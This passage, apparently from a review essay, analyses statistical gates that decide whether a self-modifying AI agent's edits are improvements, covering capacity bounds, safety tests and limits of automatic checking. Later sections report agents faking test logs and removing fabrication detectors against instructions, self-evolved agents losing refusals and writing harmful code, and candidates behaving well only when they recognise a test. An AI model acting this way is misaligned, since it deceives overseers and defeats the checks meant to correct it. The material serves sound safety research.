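If the agent starts with a 40% error rate, the best reachable version has a 10% error rate, and each accepted edit must lower the rate by at least one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 30 edits.

A gate that reuses one validation set stops accepting edits much sooner. Each accepted edit must lower the error rate on those same tasks by 2ε + τ, which is 8.2 points at capacity 10 with 10,000 tasks. An agent that starts with a 40% error rate can therefore accept at most four edits, because less than 8.2 points of error would then remain. At capacity 1,000, the same agent can't accept any edits.

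### What each half of the rule does

If the gate draws fresh tasks for every candidate, the step guarantee needs no cap, because the candidate and the incumbent are both fixed before the tasks are drawn and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the difference between their scores. With 10,000 fresh tasks and a 5% error level, a lead of 2.4 points plus the margin is enough for one decision, regardless of what the agent could become. To cover 100 decisions with the same overall error, the gate would need a lead of 3.9 points plus the margin each time, and a million tasks in total.

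With a cap of 10, the gate could make all 100 decisions on one set of 10,000 tasks. This would save 99% of the tasks but raise the threshold from 3.9 points to 7.2. A cap of 1,000 would raise the threshold to 63.3 points, making the saving worthless for most agents.

The cap also limits how far the agent's training error can differ from its true error. This limit, ε_S, is calculated in the same way for m training examples. Wang and colleagues show that the final predictor's true error rate is within 2ε_S of the best in its class. The failure probability of this guarantee is the sum of those for the training and validation bounds. The validation test alone gives no comparable guarantee because it only compares pairs of versions.

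This second guarantee assumes that the agent picks a predictor with the fewest, or nearly the fewest, training errors in its class. A language model that rewrites an instruction file after reading some failures does not search the class for such a predictor. The step guarantee does not need this assumption, because its proof requires only that both versions belong to G.

The 2025 version made the stronger claim that the final agent would come close to the best predictor in the whole of G. The revision compares the agent only with the class it ends up in. The difference matters because an agent whose every proposal fails stays in its starting class, however good the alternatives in G are.

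### Whether a cap is necessary

The theorem's "only if" rules out reliable learning without a cap when a number of examples, fixed in advance, must suffice for every predictor in the reachable set. The growing polynomials are learnable under a weaker standard, *non-uniform learnability*, which lets the number depend on which predictor the learner has to match. *Nonuniform Learnability* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the National Technical University of Athens, uses polynomials of every degree to show that the two standards differ.

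The weaker standard still has a drawback. *Understanding Machine Learning III*, a set of notes on the textbook, explains that matching polynomials of higher degree takes more data, so no single sample size is enough for all of them. But if the best classifier has a low degree, the learner will match it fairly quickly.

*Understanding Machine Learning* proves that a method called structural risk minimisation can achieve non-uniform learning. The designer lists classes of increasing capacity in advance and divides the error allowance among them. The learner then picks the predictor with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the capacity of its class.

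A gate can use the same idea. Let class k contain everything with capacity up to k on the designer's list, such as all polynomials of degree below k, and give it the allowance δ/[k(k + 1)]. With the constant again set to 1, its error bound is

ε_k = √((k + ln(k(k + 1)/δ)) / n).

The gate accepts a candidate from class j over an incumbent from class i if the candidate's validation error is lower by at least ε_i + ε_j + τ. The four-line proof still works with a separate bound for each class, so each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ. The gate can reuse its tasks, and the reachable set may have infinite capacity.

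| Candidate's class, with an incumbent from class 10 | Lead required under a fixed cap of 100 | Lead required with separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3 points + τ | 8.4 points + τ |
| 100 | 20.3 points + τ | 14.8 points + τ |

These figures are for 10,000 tasks. The separate bounds make simple edits much easier to accept, because the bound for a simple edit no longer has to account for complex versions that the agent has not used. So a hard cap is neither necessary for the step guarantee nor always the best way to get it.

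Capacity still has to stay in proportion to the data. With 10,000 tasks, no candidate from class 10,000 or above could pass this gate, because its error bound would exceed 100 points. Wang and colleagues take nearly the same position when they let K grow with the number of training examples. They describe the result as a sequence of guarantees, one for each sample size, rather than a single claim about learnability.

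The 2025 abstract called the theorem "a single boundary for safe self-modification". That is too strong for the narrower question of whether accepted edits are improvements, because either fresh tasks or a growing penalty protects an uncapped agent. The theorem also concerns the worst possible distribution of tasks, so it does not imply that an uncapped agent will do badly on the tasks it actually faces.

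### Capping each version does not cap the set

A designer cannot apply the rule by measuring each candidate's capacity as it arrives and rejecting those above K. A single fixed agent gives one pattern of passes and failures on any given set of tasks, so its capacity is zero. Every version of the coin-flip agent would therefore pass this check, even though together the versions have capacity 20 and the validation score still drifted upward.

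The 2025 version put a common limit on the capacity of each reachable class, and its proof wrongly treated this as a limit on all of them together. The revision calls that inference invalid and requires a bound on the union. Separate caps on the agent's prompt, tools and memory are likewise not enough unless they imply a cap on all the combinations, because a prompt that chooses among tools can produce patterns that neither the prompt nor the tools could produce alone.

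### Measuring the capacity of a language-model agent

Since nobody can compute the exact capacity of a complicated agent, the rule uses a *capacity proxy*, a computable number that is never lower than the true capacity of the whole set. For neural networks built from simple units called ReLUs, the 2025 version suggests a proxy proportional to W log W, where W is the number of weights. For the smallest model in the PACE experiments, which has half a billion parameters, the proxy would be about 10 billion, again with a constant of 1. The gate would then need over 40 billion validation tasks before any candidate could pass.

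That figure applies when the agent may change all its weights. If the model is frozen and the agent may edit only one instruction file, the number of possible files gives a valid proxy for capacity. A file of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000^1,000 possible versions, so the capacity is at most about 16,600. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gate then needs 23,000 tasks before any candidate can pass and 2.3 million to bring the required lead down to ten points.

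A shorter file lowers the required lead, but not enough. At 32 tokens, the length of the summaries from which Bertran and colleagues rebuilt their models, the required lead on 10,000 tasks would still be 27 points plus the margin. Nearly all the strings counted are gibberish that no proposer would write, so the true risk of overfitting is probably much lower, but no one has proved that a designer can leave them out of the count.

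The count also assumes that everything else stays fixed. An agent that writes code of any length can implement a lookup table for any number of tasks, which makes its capacity infinite. An agent that adds to its memory during use, or calls a tool that someone else updates, can change its behaviour without making an edit that the gate would check.

Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They say that the rule is only as reliable as its proxy, that a proxy may be loose or hard to maintain when components combine, and that finding good proxies is the main open problem, which they call "practical rather than conceptual". For language-model agents, though, using the rule at all depends on solving this problem, because the proxies that are easy to prove valid reject nearly every useful edit.

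Work that cites the theorem uses other constraints. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites both its harness and its strategy for rewriting the harness, while the model stays frozen. The paper discusses the theorem as a way to understand the limits of such systems, but its design constrains the agent with a fixed outer layer of code and with data splits that the agent does not control. Neither bounds the capacity of the harness code the agent may write.

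### Do worst-case bounds matter for modern models?

Large neural networks often have enough capacity to fit random labels, so bounds like the one above don't rule out poor performance on new data. In practice, the networks usually do well. One could object that a theory that fails to explain ordinary deep learning is of little use for understanding self-modifying agents.

Wang and colleagues reply that they do not claim overparameterised models fail. Such models benefit from regular structure in the data and from training methods that favour simple solutions. But a fixed high-capacity model differs from an agent that keeps enlarging its own class of predictors based on the same finite evidence. Without a limit on that growth, they argue, the agent eventually loses any general guarantee and depends on luck in its data.

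This answers the objection to the theorem, which concerns guarantees for every possible distribution, but it is a weaker argument for adding a cap to a gate. The designer can instead test each edit on fresh tasks. The guarantee for each edit then doesn't depend on capacity, so the designer doesn't have to rely on worst-case capacity bounds or on neural networks behaving well. The cap is most useful when fresh tasks are scarce, but the rule then requires impossibly large leads.

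These guarantees, like the run-level ones, assume that the distribution of tasks does not change. Wang and colleagues say that analyzing agents that collect their own data or face changing tasks would require different mathematics.

### May the proposer see the validation results?

The revised paper gives two different conditions for reusing one validation set. The main text says that the gate may reuse the set adaptively if the designer fixed G, the cap and the thresholds before seeing it. Appendix C also requires the edit proposals to be fixed beforehand. If validation outcomes influence the proposals, it says, the gate needs a fresh split, a reusable holdout or a separate analysis.

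The proof supports the main text because its error bound covers every predictor in G at once, however the proposer found it. If the bound holds and G contains every version the proposer could write, even a proposer that has read every validation answer cannot get a false improvement past the gate. If those versions could store answers to 500 tasks, the capacity of G would be at least 500, and the required lead would already account for that capacity.

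The error bound may not hold if someone chose G, the cap or the thresholds after looking at the validation tasks. The appendix's stricter advice is sensible for anyone who doubts that the proxy is valid, because if the real capacity is higher than K, the guarantee for reused tasks no longer holds, while a test on fresh tasks remains valid. Neither version of the advice helps if the agent can alter the gate, a possibility that Wang and colleagues exclude by assumption.

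### Capacity is not capability

Capacity here means VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of success and failure a set of agents can produce. A set containing only one agent has capacity zero, however capable that agent is, so a capacity cap does not limit how powerful an agent can become.

Adding a single agent to a set, however skilled or dangerous that agent is, raises the set's capacity by at most one. If the enlarged set shatters k tasks, the original set must produce every pattern on those tasks except perhaps one. Each pattern on the first k − 1 tasks can be completed in two ways on the last task, and the original set produces at least one of them, so it already shattered k − 1 tasks.

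Suppose an agent may choose among 512 instruction files for a fixed model, which gives a capacity of at most 9. If the developers also let it use the same files with a much stronger model, there are 1,024 possible versions and the capacity is at most 10. With 10,000 tasks, the lead required by Hoeffding's inequality rises from 4.5 points to 4.6. Switching to the stronger model may give the agent the ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it barely changes the capacity that the cap limits.

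A set of lookup tables filled with arbitrary answers has enormous capacity but no skill. A capacity cap would exclude it, but it would also exclude many harmless edits, such as a long list of notes about individual customers.

Wang and colleagues call self-improvement "safe" when the true error rate falls and the agent can still learn from its data. They add that safety also requires suitable objectives, which the cap does not provide. The earlier instruction to delete old files without asking could pass both gates if its class lay inside G, and the proven guarantee of a lower error rate would still hold.

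## Harms that the validation score does not measure

Even if every change that the gate accepts raises the true score, the agent can start to fail at tasks it used to solve, do worse on the tasks that users bring, or leak data in ways that no test checks. It can also become more likely to cause a disaster too rare to affect the average noticeably.

### Losing tasks the agent used to solve

All of an agent's tasks share its prompts, tools, memory and control rules, so an edit that repairs one kind of failure can cause another. A proposer that is given only failed attempts can't detect this. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a gate with a "seesaw constraint", which rejects a candidate if it fails any task the system has recorded as solved. This is much stricter than the rule in Zhang and colleagues' *Self-Harness*, which compares only totals.

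A check that strict is very sensitive to noise. Suppose the record lists 100 solved tasks and the agent passes each of them 95% of the time. With one attempt per task, a candidate identical to the incumbent would fail at least one task 99.4% of the time. *HarnessX* allows two attempts per task on the GAIA benchmark. If one success in two attempts counts as a pass, the chance of failing at least one task falls to 22%, but under the same rule it is 98% for an agent that passes each task 80% of the time per attempt.

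When an edit helps some tasks and harms others, *HarnessX* can also keep both versions. It routes each new task to the version with the best record on similar tasks, and checks a candidate edit only against the solved tasks assigned to the version it would change. Protecting solved tasks then depends on routing tasks to the right version. Wei and colleagues note that a retention check has to cover the combination that is deployed, including merged edits and shared routers.

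In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow some losses on solved tasks but require larger gains on failed ones. They call their rule Two-Gate validation, but it has no capacity cap and differs from Wang and colleagues' Two-Gate rule, so *gain-and-retention rule* is a less confusing name.

The rule splits the incumbent's tasks into failed and retained ones. A task that the incumbent fails 30% of the time counts as 0.3 of a failed task and 0.7 of a retained one. Let Z be the incumbent's overall failure rate, and define

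- L = Z × (average change in score on failed tasks);
- D = the average size of the change on retained tasks, counting gains and losses alike.

The true gain is then

L + (1 − Z) × (average change on retained tasks),

which is at least L − (1 − Z)D. If D is no more than some limit δ, the condition L > (1 − Z)δ is enough to guarantee that the true score rises.

Suppose an incumbent agent always gets the same result on the same task and fails 30% of tasks. A candidate that solves a third of those failures gains L = 10 points from them. If it loses 5% of the tasks that the incumbent solved, the overall gain is 10 − 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 points. If it loses 15% of them, the overall change is 10 − 0.7 × 15 = −0.5 points, so the candidate is slightly worse than the incumbent.

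### Testing gain and retention

The gate sees only estimates of these quantities, written L̂, D̂ and Ẑ, with error bounds ε_L, ε_D and ε_Z. It accepts a candidate if L̂ ≥ τ, D̂ ≤ δ and

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0.

The chance of accepting a candidate whose true gain is below Δ is at most a chosen level β. By the union bound, the chance of making this error at least once in a run is at most the sum of the βs, as in the Statistical Gödel Machine. The total gain is therefore at least the sum of the Δs for accepted changes, with probability at least one minus the sum of the βs.

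The gate must rerun both the incumbent and the candidate on the failed tasks to get an unbiased estimate. Suppose the incumbent has a 70% chance of passing each task and fails 30 out of 100 in one run. It would pass about 21 of those 30 on a second attempt. A gate that compared the candidate's new results with the recorded failures would credit an identical candidate with about 21 repairs. Cai and colleagues also require testing on failures the proposer did not see, and they collect new records after each adoption because the old ones describe the previous incumbent.

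Noise also inflates D, because random gains and losses both count as change instead of canceling out. If two identical agents each pass a task 80% of the time and the gate runs each agent three times, their measured pass rates on that task differ by 23 points on average. The gate needs to run each task many times before the measured D can be small.

The rule also has a performance ceiling. No candidate can gain more than the incumbent's remaining shortfall, 1 − J, where J is the incumbent's true score. But the rule requires a gain on failed tasks large enough to cover the whole permitted change on retained tasks, as if all of it were loss. It can therefore accept nothing unless

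J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − (measurement error).

With pass-or-fail tasks, exact measurement and δ = 5 points, the ceiling is 95.2%. Measurement error lowers it a lot. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 failed tasks, 2,000 randomly sampled tasks and 20,000 runs of each agent on every task, at a combined error level of about 11%. This evaluation would take about 100 million agent runs. By their formulas, a gate with δ = 5 points would then accept a candidate that repaired every failure only if the incumbent failed at least 22% of its tasks.

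An alternative rule uses the losses measured for the particular candidate instead of the permitted change. Suppose an incumbent fails 4% of tasks, and a candidate repairs half of those failures but loses 0.5% of the solved tasks. The first rule rejects the candidate at δ = 5 points, because the incumbent's 4% failure rate is less than 0.96 × 5%. Under the alternative, the gain is 2 − 0.96 × 0.5, or about 1.5 points, and the gate can accept the candidate if the measurements are precise enough. Reaching that precision takes many more runs near a perfect score. In the case that Cai and colleagues analyse, halving the remaining shortfall roughly quadruples both the number of tasks and the number of runs per task in their design, so the total number of runs rises about sixteenfold.

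A plain paired test can certify a rise in the average with far less data. The gain-and-retention rule also limits how much results on solved tasks change, but only on average. With δ = 5 points, a group that makes up 5% of retained tasks could go from always solved to never solved. Cai and colleagues offer a stricter version that limits the average change over the worst-affected share α of retained tasks, which protects every group at least that large. In the worst case, it needs about 1/α times as much data, or 20 times as much for groups of 5%.

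They tried a related rule on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three methods of generating edits produced 96 outputs each. On separate audit tasks, 26 to 39% of the outputs met the target of L ≥ 5 points and D ≤ 50 points, but only two of the 288 passed validation. By the sufficient condition above, meeting this target would guarantee improvement only for an agent that fails more than 90% of its tasks.

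### When the tasks change

A gain on one mix of tasks can be a loss on another. In this example, the candidate is better at Python and worse at Java:

| | Python tasks | Java tasks | Average with 80% Python | Average with 40% Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 70% | 50% | 66% | 58% |
| Candidate | 80% | 40% | 72% | 56% |

If a candidate scores ten points higher than the current agent on Python tasks and ten points lower on all others, a gate whose validation set is 80% Python correctly measures a gain of six points. But if only 40% of users' tasks are in Python, the average score on their tasks falls by two points when the candidate is adopted.

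Cai and colleagues bound how far the gain in deployment can fall short of the measured gain. Let η be the largest difference between a version's true score on the evaluation tasks and its true score on the deployment tasks, across the agent's current version and every version it might adopt. The shortfall can be as large as 2η, because the mismatch may make the candidate look too good and the current version look too bad. In the table, η is 16 points, so the bound allows a loss of 26 points when the actual loss is two. The bound is a worst-case correction, and even a moderate mismatch cancels the guarantee for a typical edit.

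Changes in the mix of tasks over time have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues measure the shift between rounds by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two rounds' task distributions give to any one set of tasks. Over a run, the guaranteed improvement is the sum of the certified gains minus the sum of these shifts. The shifts are subtracted even in rounds when the gate rejects every change. If the mix moves by one percentage point per round, the shifts over 50 rounds cancel 50 points of certified gains in the worst case.

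Developers can estimate the mismatch by sorting tasks into categories and comparing how often each category appears in evaluation and in deployment. This takes relatively little work because nobody has to grade the tasks. With 20 categories and 1,000 tasks from each source, the formula from Cai and colleagues gives an error of up to 23 points at 95% confidence, which falls to 2.3 points with 100,000 tasks from each source. The method assumes that each version scores about equally on all tasks within a category.

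An update can itself change the tasks the agent receives. If a coding agent becomes good at database migrations, its users may start giving it larger and riskier ones. The gate's decision would need to account for this effect, but the new tasks arrive only after the candidate is adopted. Cai and colleagues add a bound on the effect to the required gain. They acknowledge that the bound must be available before deployment, but their theory does not supply one.

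### Properties missing from the score

Coding benchmarks usually check whether the program works, so an edit that leads the agent to falsely tell users it ran tests would not change the score. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. The agent later reused the tool on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that someone might use to identify the patients.

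Cai and colleagues also give a condition under which a higher score implies a better outcome by the designer's standard. If the score is within ε of the outcome's real value for every task and output, a gain of γ in the score means a real gain of at least γ − 2ε. This helps when the score is slightly inaccurate, but not when it omits something serious. If an agent passes a task by sending customer records to a stranger, the score is 1 and the real value may be 0, in which case ε is 1 and the condition does not guarantee any real gain.

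Shao and colleagues measured how self-improvement affects safety. In one experiment, an agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B repaired software for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, with and without the stored strategies. In another experiment, a search program improved a workflow for programming problems over 20 iterations, and the researchers chose the version that scored highest on the problems' test set. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed three models through 500 steps of self-training with two algorithms.

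| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful requests carried out | Capability gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies (Shao and colleagues) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% | None |
| Workflow (Shao and colleagues) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% | Final choice by test score |
| Model weights (*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*) | 96–99% | 70–75% | – | None |

The workflow experiment is the most relevant to validation gates, because it used a capability score to choose which version to keep. The chosen workflow generated three answers and then selected or combined them, and this last step favoured detailed answers. For one harmful request, it favoured a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation. The same preference may well have raised scores on ordinary programming problems, in which case a gate that measured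 only those problems would not have rejected the workflow.

The stored strategies came from ordinary software repairs, so nobody had taught the agent to comply with harmful requests. However, comparing the agent with and without stored text cannot show whether these particular strategies lowered refusals or whether any long text about coding would have done the same. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, which suggests that the way the memories were presented explains part of the drop.

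They also found that every model they tested became less safe after training on data it had generated, again with no gate on the updates. In two of the models, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, most of the safety loss came in the first 200 steps. The paper calls this loss an inherent risk of unconstrained self-evolution, but results from two training algorithms are not enough to establish that.

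Some of the most striking figures in *Your Agent May Misevolve* do not measure a change. When eight models created tools and reused them in security-sensitive tasks, 65.5% of the cases were unsafe, but there was no earlier version for comparison. With another memory system, several leading models acted against the interests of users or the business in over 60% of cases, and in none without memory. The researchers wrote those memories by hand, so the result shows that models can draw bad lessons from experience, but not how often an agent would accumulate such experience on its own.

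Later work has extended the before-and-after comparison. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies two systems that store experience while keeping the model fixed. One of them, Agent Workflow Memory, has no validation gate. In *SEABench* (2026), the evolved agents completed more tasks than the originals in all but one combination of model and changed component, yet they had more safety failures. A gate based on task completion would therefore have favoured the evolved agents in nearly all combinations. The benchmark searches for situations in which pressure from users or the environment leads to unsafe behaviour, so its failure rates do not indicate how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

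### Putting safety tests into the gate

If a capability score misses a loss of safety, the natural remedy is to measure safety too and reject any candidate that fails that test. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed a general method for this. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh replace a decision rule only if a lower confidence bound on the new rule's performance exceeds a level the user chooses. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extend the idea to any measurable undesirable behaviour and call such algorithms *Seldonian*.

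The designer writes a function g that measures the behaviour, scaled so that values up to zero are acceptable, and chooses a tolerable error probability δ. For data D and a learning algorithm a, the requirement is

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to meet the requirement. It then computes an upper confidence bound on g from the second part. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". A self-modifying agent would then keep the incumbent, provided the incumbent itself is acceptable.

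A Seldonian gate accepts a candidate only if it has been shown to be safe. With too few safety tests, it will accept nothing, whereas a gate that rejects only candidates proved to be unsafe will accept almost anything.

Even a small safety test would have caught the declines that Shao and colleagues measured. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 160 requests, on which the agent with stored strategies went from 159 refusals to 87 and the evolved workflow went from 58 to 9. On a test of 20 requests, the agent with stored strategies would have refused about nine fewer. The experiments are therefore good evidence against gates that measure only capability, but not against gates that also test safety.

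A tighter limit makes the test much harder to pass. Suppose a Seldonian gate requires 95% confidence that the agent carries out fewer than 2% of harmful requests. If the candidate carries out none of 160 test requests, the upper bound on its rate is 1.9%, and it passes. If it carries out one, the bound rises to 2.9%, and it fails. The original agent, which carried out one request in 160, would also have failed.

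One gate can test several requirements. A candidate that violates one of them must still pass that requirement's test, so adding other tests does not raise its chance of being accepted in a single decision. More tests do make good candidates harder to accept. If an acceptable candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. The limits should be absolute or relative to the original agent, because small losses allowed relative to each new incumbent can accumulate, as in bio-creep.

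Someone still has to think of each property and find a way to measure it. A test of refusals would not have revealed the postal codes in the medical records.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Suppose an edit raises an agent's pass rate by five percentage points but also raises its chance of deleting a company's database from one in 100,000 tasks to one in 10,000. If the scoring program counts a deletion as one failed task, the extra deletions lower the score by less than 0.01 percentage points, so the true score still rises even though the agent is ten times as likely to delete the database.

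Giving severe failures a larger penalty makes the true score reflect the danger, but the gate must then estimate a much more variable quantity. If a deletion counts as 10,000 ordinary failures, the range of possible scores grows by a factor of about 10,000. The number of tasks required by Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the range, so it increases by a factor of about 100 million. Tests that adapt to the observed variance can need fewer tasks, but a sample with no deletions provides little information about how often deletions happen.

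A direct safety test faces the same limit. If an agent fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%. For small p, this gives

p ≤ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical *rule of three*, 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is probably below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4.7 million trials.

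Controlling the error rate over a whole run increases these numbers. The table shows how many failure-free trials a candidate needs in a single test at the 5% level, and in the tenth and hundredth tests under the Statistical Gödel Machine's error allowances with δ = 0.05.

| Failure rate to rule out | Single test | 10th test | 100th test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 770 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,700 | 12,200 |
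| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 7.7 million | 12.2 million |

Without further assumptions, each candidate needs its own trials, because an edit can change the failure rate. At one minute per trial, three million trials would take 5.7 years of agent time, although a developer could run many in parallel.

A small test can easily miss rare, severe failures. An agent that causes a severe failure once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 trials without one. Over a million tasks in use, it would cause about 100 such failures.

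The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the tasks the agent will face. Shao and colleagues note that malicious code hidden in an outside tool may stay inactive during testing and run only when it receives a particular input. Three million trials without that input would not show what happens when an attacker supplies it. Developers can search for such inputs deliberately, as the *SEABench* stress tests do for unsafe behaviour, and any failure they find is a good reason to reject a candidate. But if the search finds nothing, the 3/n bound does not apply to ordinary use, because the test inputs were not a random sample of the agent's tasks.

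## Candidates that respond to the gate

All the statistical guarantees assume that a candidate behaves the same under test as in use, and code with a hidden trigger breaks that assumption. They also assume gate integrity, meaning that no candidate can interfere with the gate. The guarantees cover less if the first assumption fails, and don't hold at all if the second does.

### A program that is good only if rejected

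Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automatic gate could ever be perfect. They treat each version of an agent as a computer program, and the gate as another program that must always finish and answer "accept" or "reject". A perfect gate would be *sound*, never accepting a candidate that is not an improvement, and *complete*, never rejecting one that is. The gate may analyse the candidate's code by any method, so the question does not depend on sampling error.

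Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Take an incumbent that outputs 0, and a candidate that does the following:

1. Run the gate on the incumbent and on the candidate's own code.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can refer to its own full code in this way. The gate always finishes, so the candidate does too, and there are two cases:

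- **The gate accepts.** The candidate outputs 0 and scores no higher than the incumbent, so the gate has accepted a candidate that is no improvement.
- **The gate rejects.** The candidate outputs 1 and beats the incumbent, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

Anyone who has a gate's code can build such a candidate for it, so a more sophisticated gate does not solve the problem. The argument also applies to more realistic scores, such as the success rate on a benchmark, as long as the score depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and some program scores higher than another.

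A designer might ask only for a program that searches the proposer's list and returns one improvement whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues prove that this is impossible too, even if the search program can read the proposer's code. In their proof, the proposer offers one special candidate, which outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise, and fills the rest of the list with copies of the incumbent. If the search picks the special candidate, that candidate is no better than the incumbent. If it picks anything else, or nothing, it has missed an improvement.

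### What the theorem rules out

The result for gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953), as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. By that theorem, if a behavioural property holds for some programs but not others, no program can decide in every case whether it holds. For a fixed incumbent, "scores higher than the incumbent" is such a property. The new proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats a given gate, and the result about searching goes beyond Rice's theorem.

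The theorem rules out only gates that are both sound and complete. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and so is one that requires a formal proof of improvement, like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, although the proof requirement makes it miss infinitely many real improvements. The Statistical Gödel Machine also gives up completeness. It limits the chance of a false acceptance but does not guarantee that it will accept any particular improvement, so the theorem does not contradict its guarantee.

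Randomness does not make a perfect gate possible. Suppose a gate that tosses coins always finished, accepted every improvement with probability at least two-thirds, and accepted anything else with probability at most one-third. A deterministic program could try every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it was at least one-half. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist.

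Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its verdicts, from a reviewer's comments or by querying it. In the earlier coin-flip example, 20 verdicts were enough to raise the validation score by 19 points. Developers could block all these channels, but the loop would then lose the feedback it learns from.

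The theorem is a worst-case result and does not imply that real agents will propose the program in the proof. It also applies only to fully automatic gates, not to gates that use human input.

### Time limits and a decline they can hide

Real gates limit how long each test may run. Suppose an answer counts only if the program produces it within T steps, and the proposer has a limited time to write a limited number of candidates. The gate can then run every candidate for T steps and return the first that beats the incumbent. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound and finds an improvement whenever the list contains one. The earlier trick fails because the gate takes longer than T steps, so a candidate that ran the gate would time out and score 0.

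If rewards can be arbitrary real numbers, even a gate with time limits cannot always determine which of two scores is higher. It can still require a margin and accept a candidate only when its estimate is precise enough to show a lead of at least that much.

With a time limit, the guarantee covers only the timed score. Moser and colleagues construct a run in which every accepted change raises this score and lowers the number of tasks the agent could solve without a limit. With ten tasks, the run looks like this:

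| Accepted changes | Solved in time (the measured score) | Solved too slowly | Never solved | Solvable without a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each change speeds up one task and breaks another that the agent was solving too slowly to get credit for. No candidate in this run reacts to the gate or tries to deceive it. An ordinary edit could have the same effect. For example, an instruction to abandon difficult problems early might help a coding agent finish more easy ones in time but make it give up on problems it would eventually have solved.

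Larger samples and stricter tests would not prevent this. The Statistical Gödel Machine certifies a rise in whatever score its designer declares, so it could correctly certify all five changes. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional re-evaluation with a longer time limit. This reveals the loss if the new limit is long enough to include the slow solutions. They do not determine how fast the decline could be if the proposer adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

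### Recognising a test

The candidate in Moser and colleagues' proof gives the same output under test as in use. A language-model agent may behave differently under test, even without running the gate, if it notices a clue that the task is artificial, such as an odd folder name or wording typical of benchmarks. The ability to notice such clues is known as *evaluation awareness*.

Suppose a candidate recognises a share ρ of the validation tasks as tests and treats the others as ordinary work. Scores run from 0 to 1, so its average score under test can exceed its average score in use by at most ρ. If ρ is 10% and the incumbent behaves the same way in both settings, a true gain of six points under test could accompany a loss of up to four points in use.

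When an agent rarely fails, recognising only some of the test tasks is enough to make the test misleading. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 5% of ordinary tasks, but never in a task it recognises as a test. The table shows its chance of completing 300 test tasks without an unauthorised deletion.

| Share of test tasks recognised | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| None | Less than one in a million |
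| 90% | 22% |
| 99% | 86% |

By the rule of three, a clean record would lead the developers to believe that the failure rate was probably below 1%.

If the underlying model can detect when it is being tested, the incumbent and the candidate may both behave better under test. A gate that compares the two then cancels part of this effect, but a gate that holds the candidate to a fixed limit, such as carrying out fewer than 2% of harmful requests, does not.

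A gate also can't distinguish a candidate that is always careful from one that is careful only under test, if both behave identically in every test. Which one it adopts depends on what the proposer happens to write. The correction by Cai and colleagues for differences between evaluation and deployment covers this case in principle, but their method of comparing task categories would not detect it, because the agent could behave differently within each category even if the categories matched perfectly.

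### Evidence from self-modifying systems

Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine with researchers at the University of British Columbia. The company's account of the system, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes two examples of agents producing false evidence about themselves. In one, an agent that should have run unit tests on its code ran none and wrote a log that looked like the output of successful tests. The log became part of the text the agent worked from, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

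Sakana AI describes this as hacking the reward function. But the coding benchmarks run their own tests on the finished code, so the false log probably did not raise the agent's score directly. Its clearest effect was to mislead the agent about its own work.

The other example is more relevant to gates. The researchers asked the system to reduce this kind of fabrication and scored it using markers they had added to detect faked tool use. Many of the edits addressed the problem. Some removed the markers, although the instructions explicitly forbade this, and one such version got a perfect score. The researchers caught it because the archive records every change.

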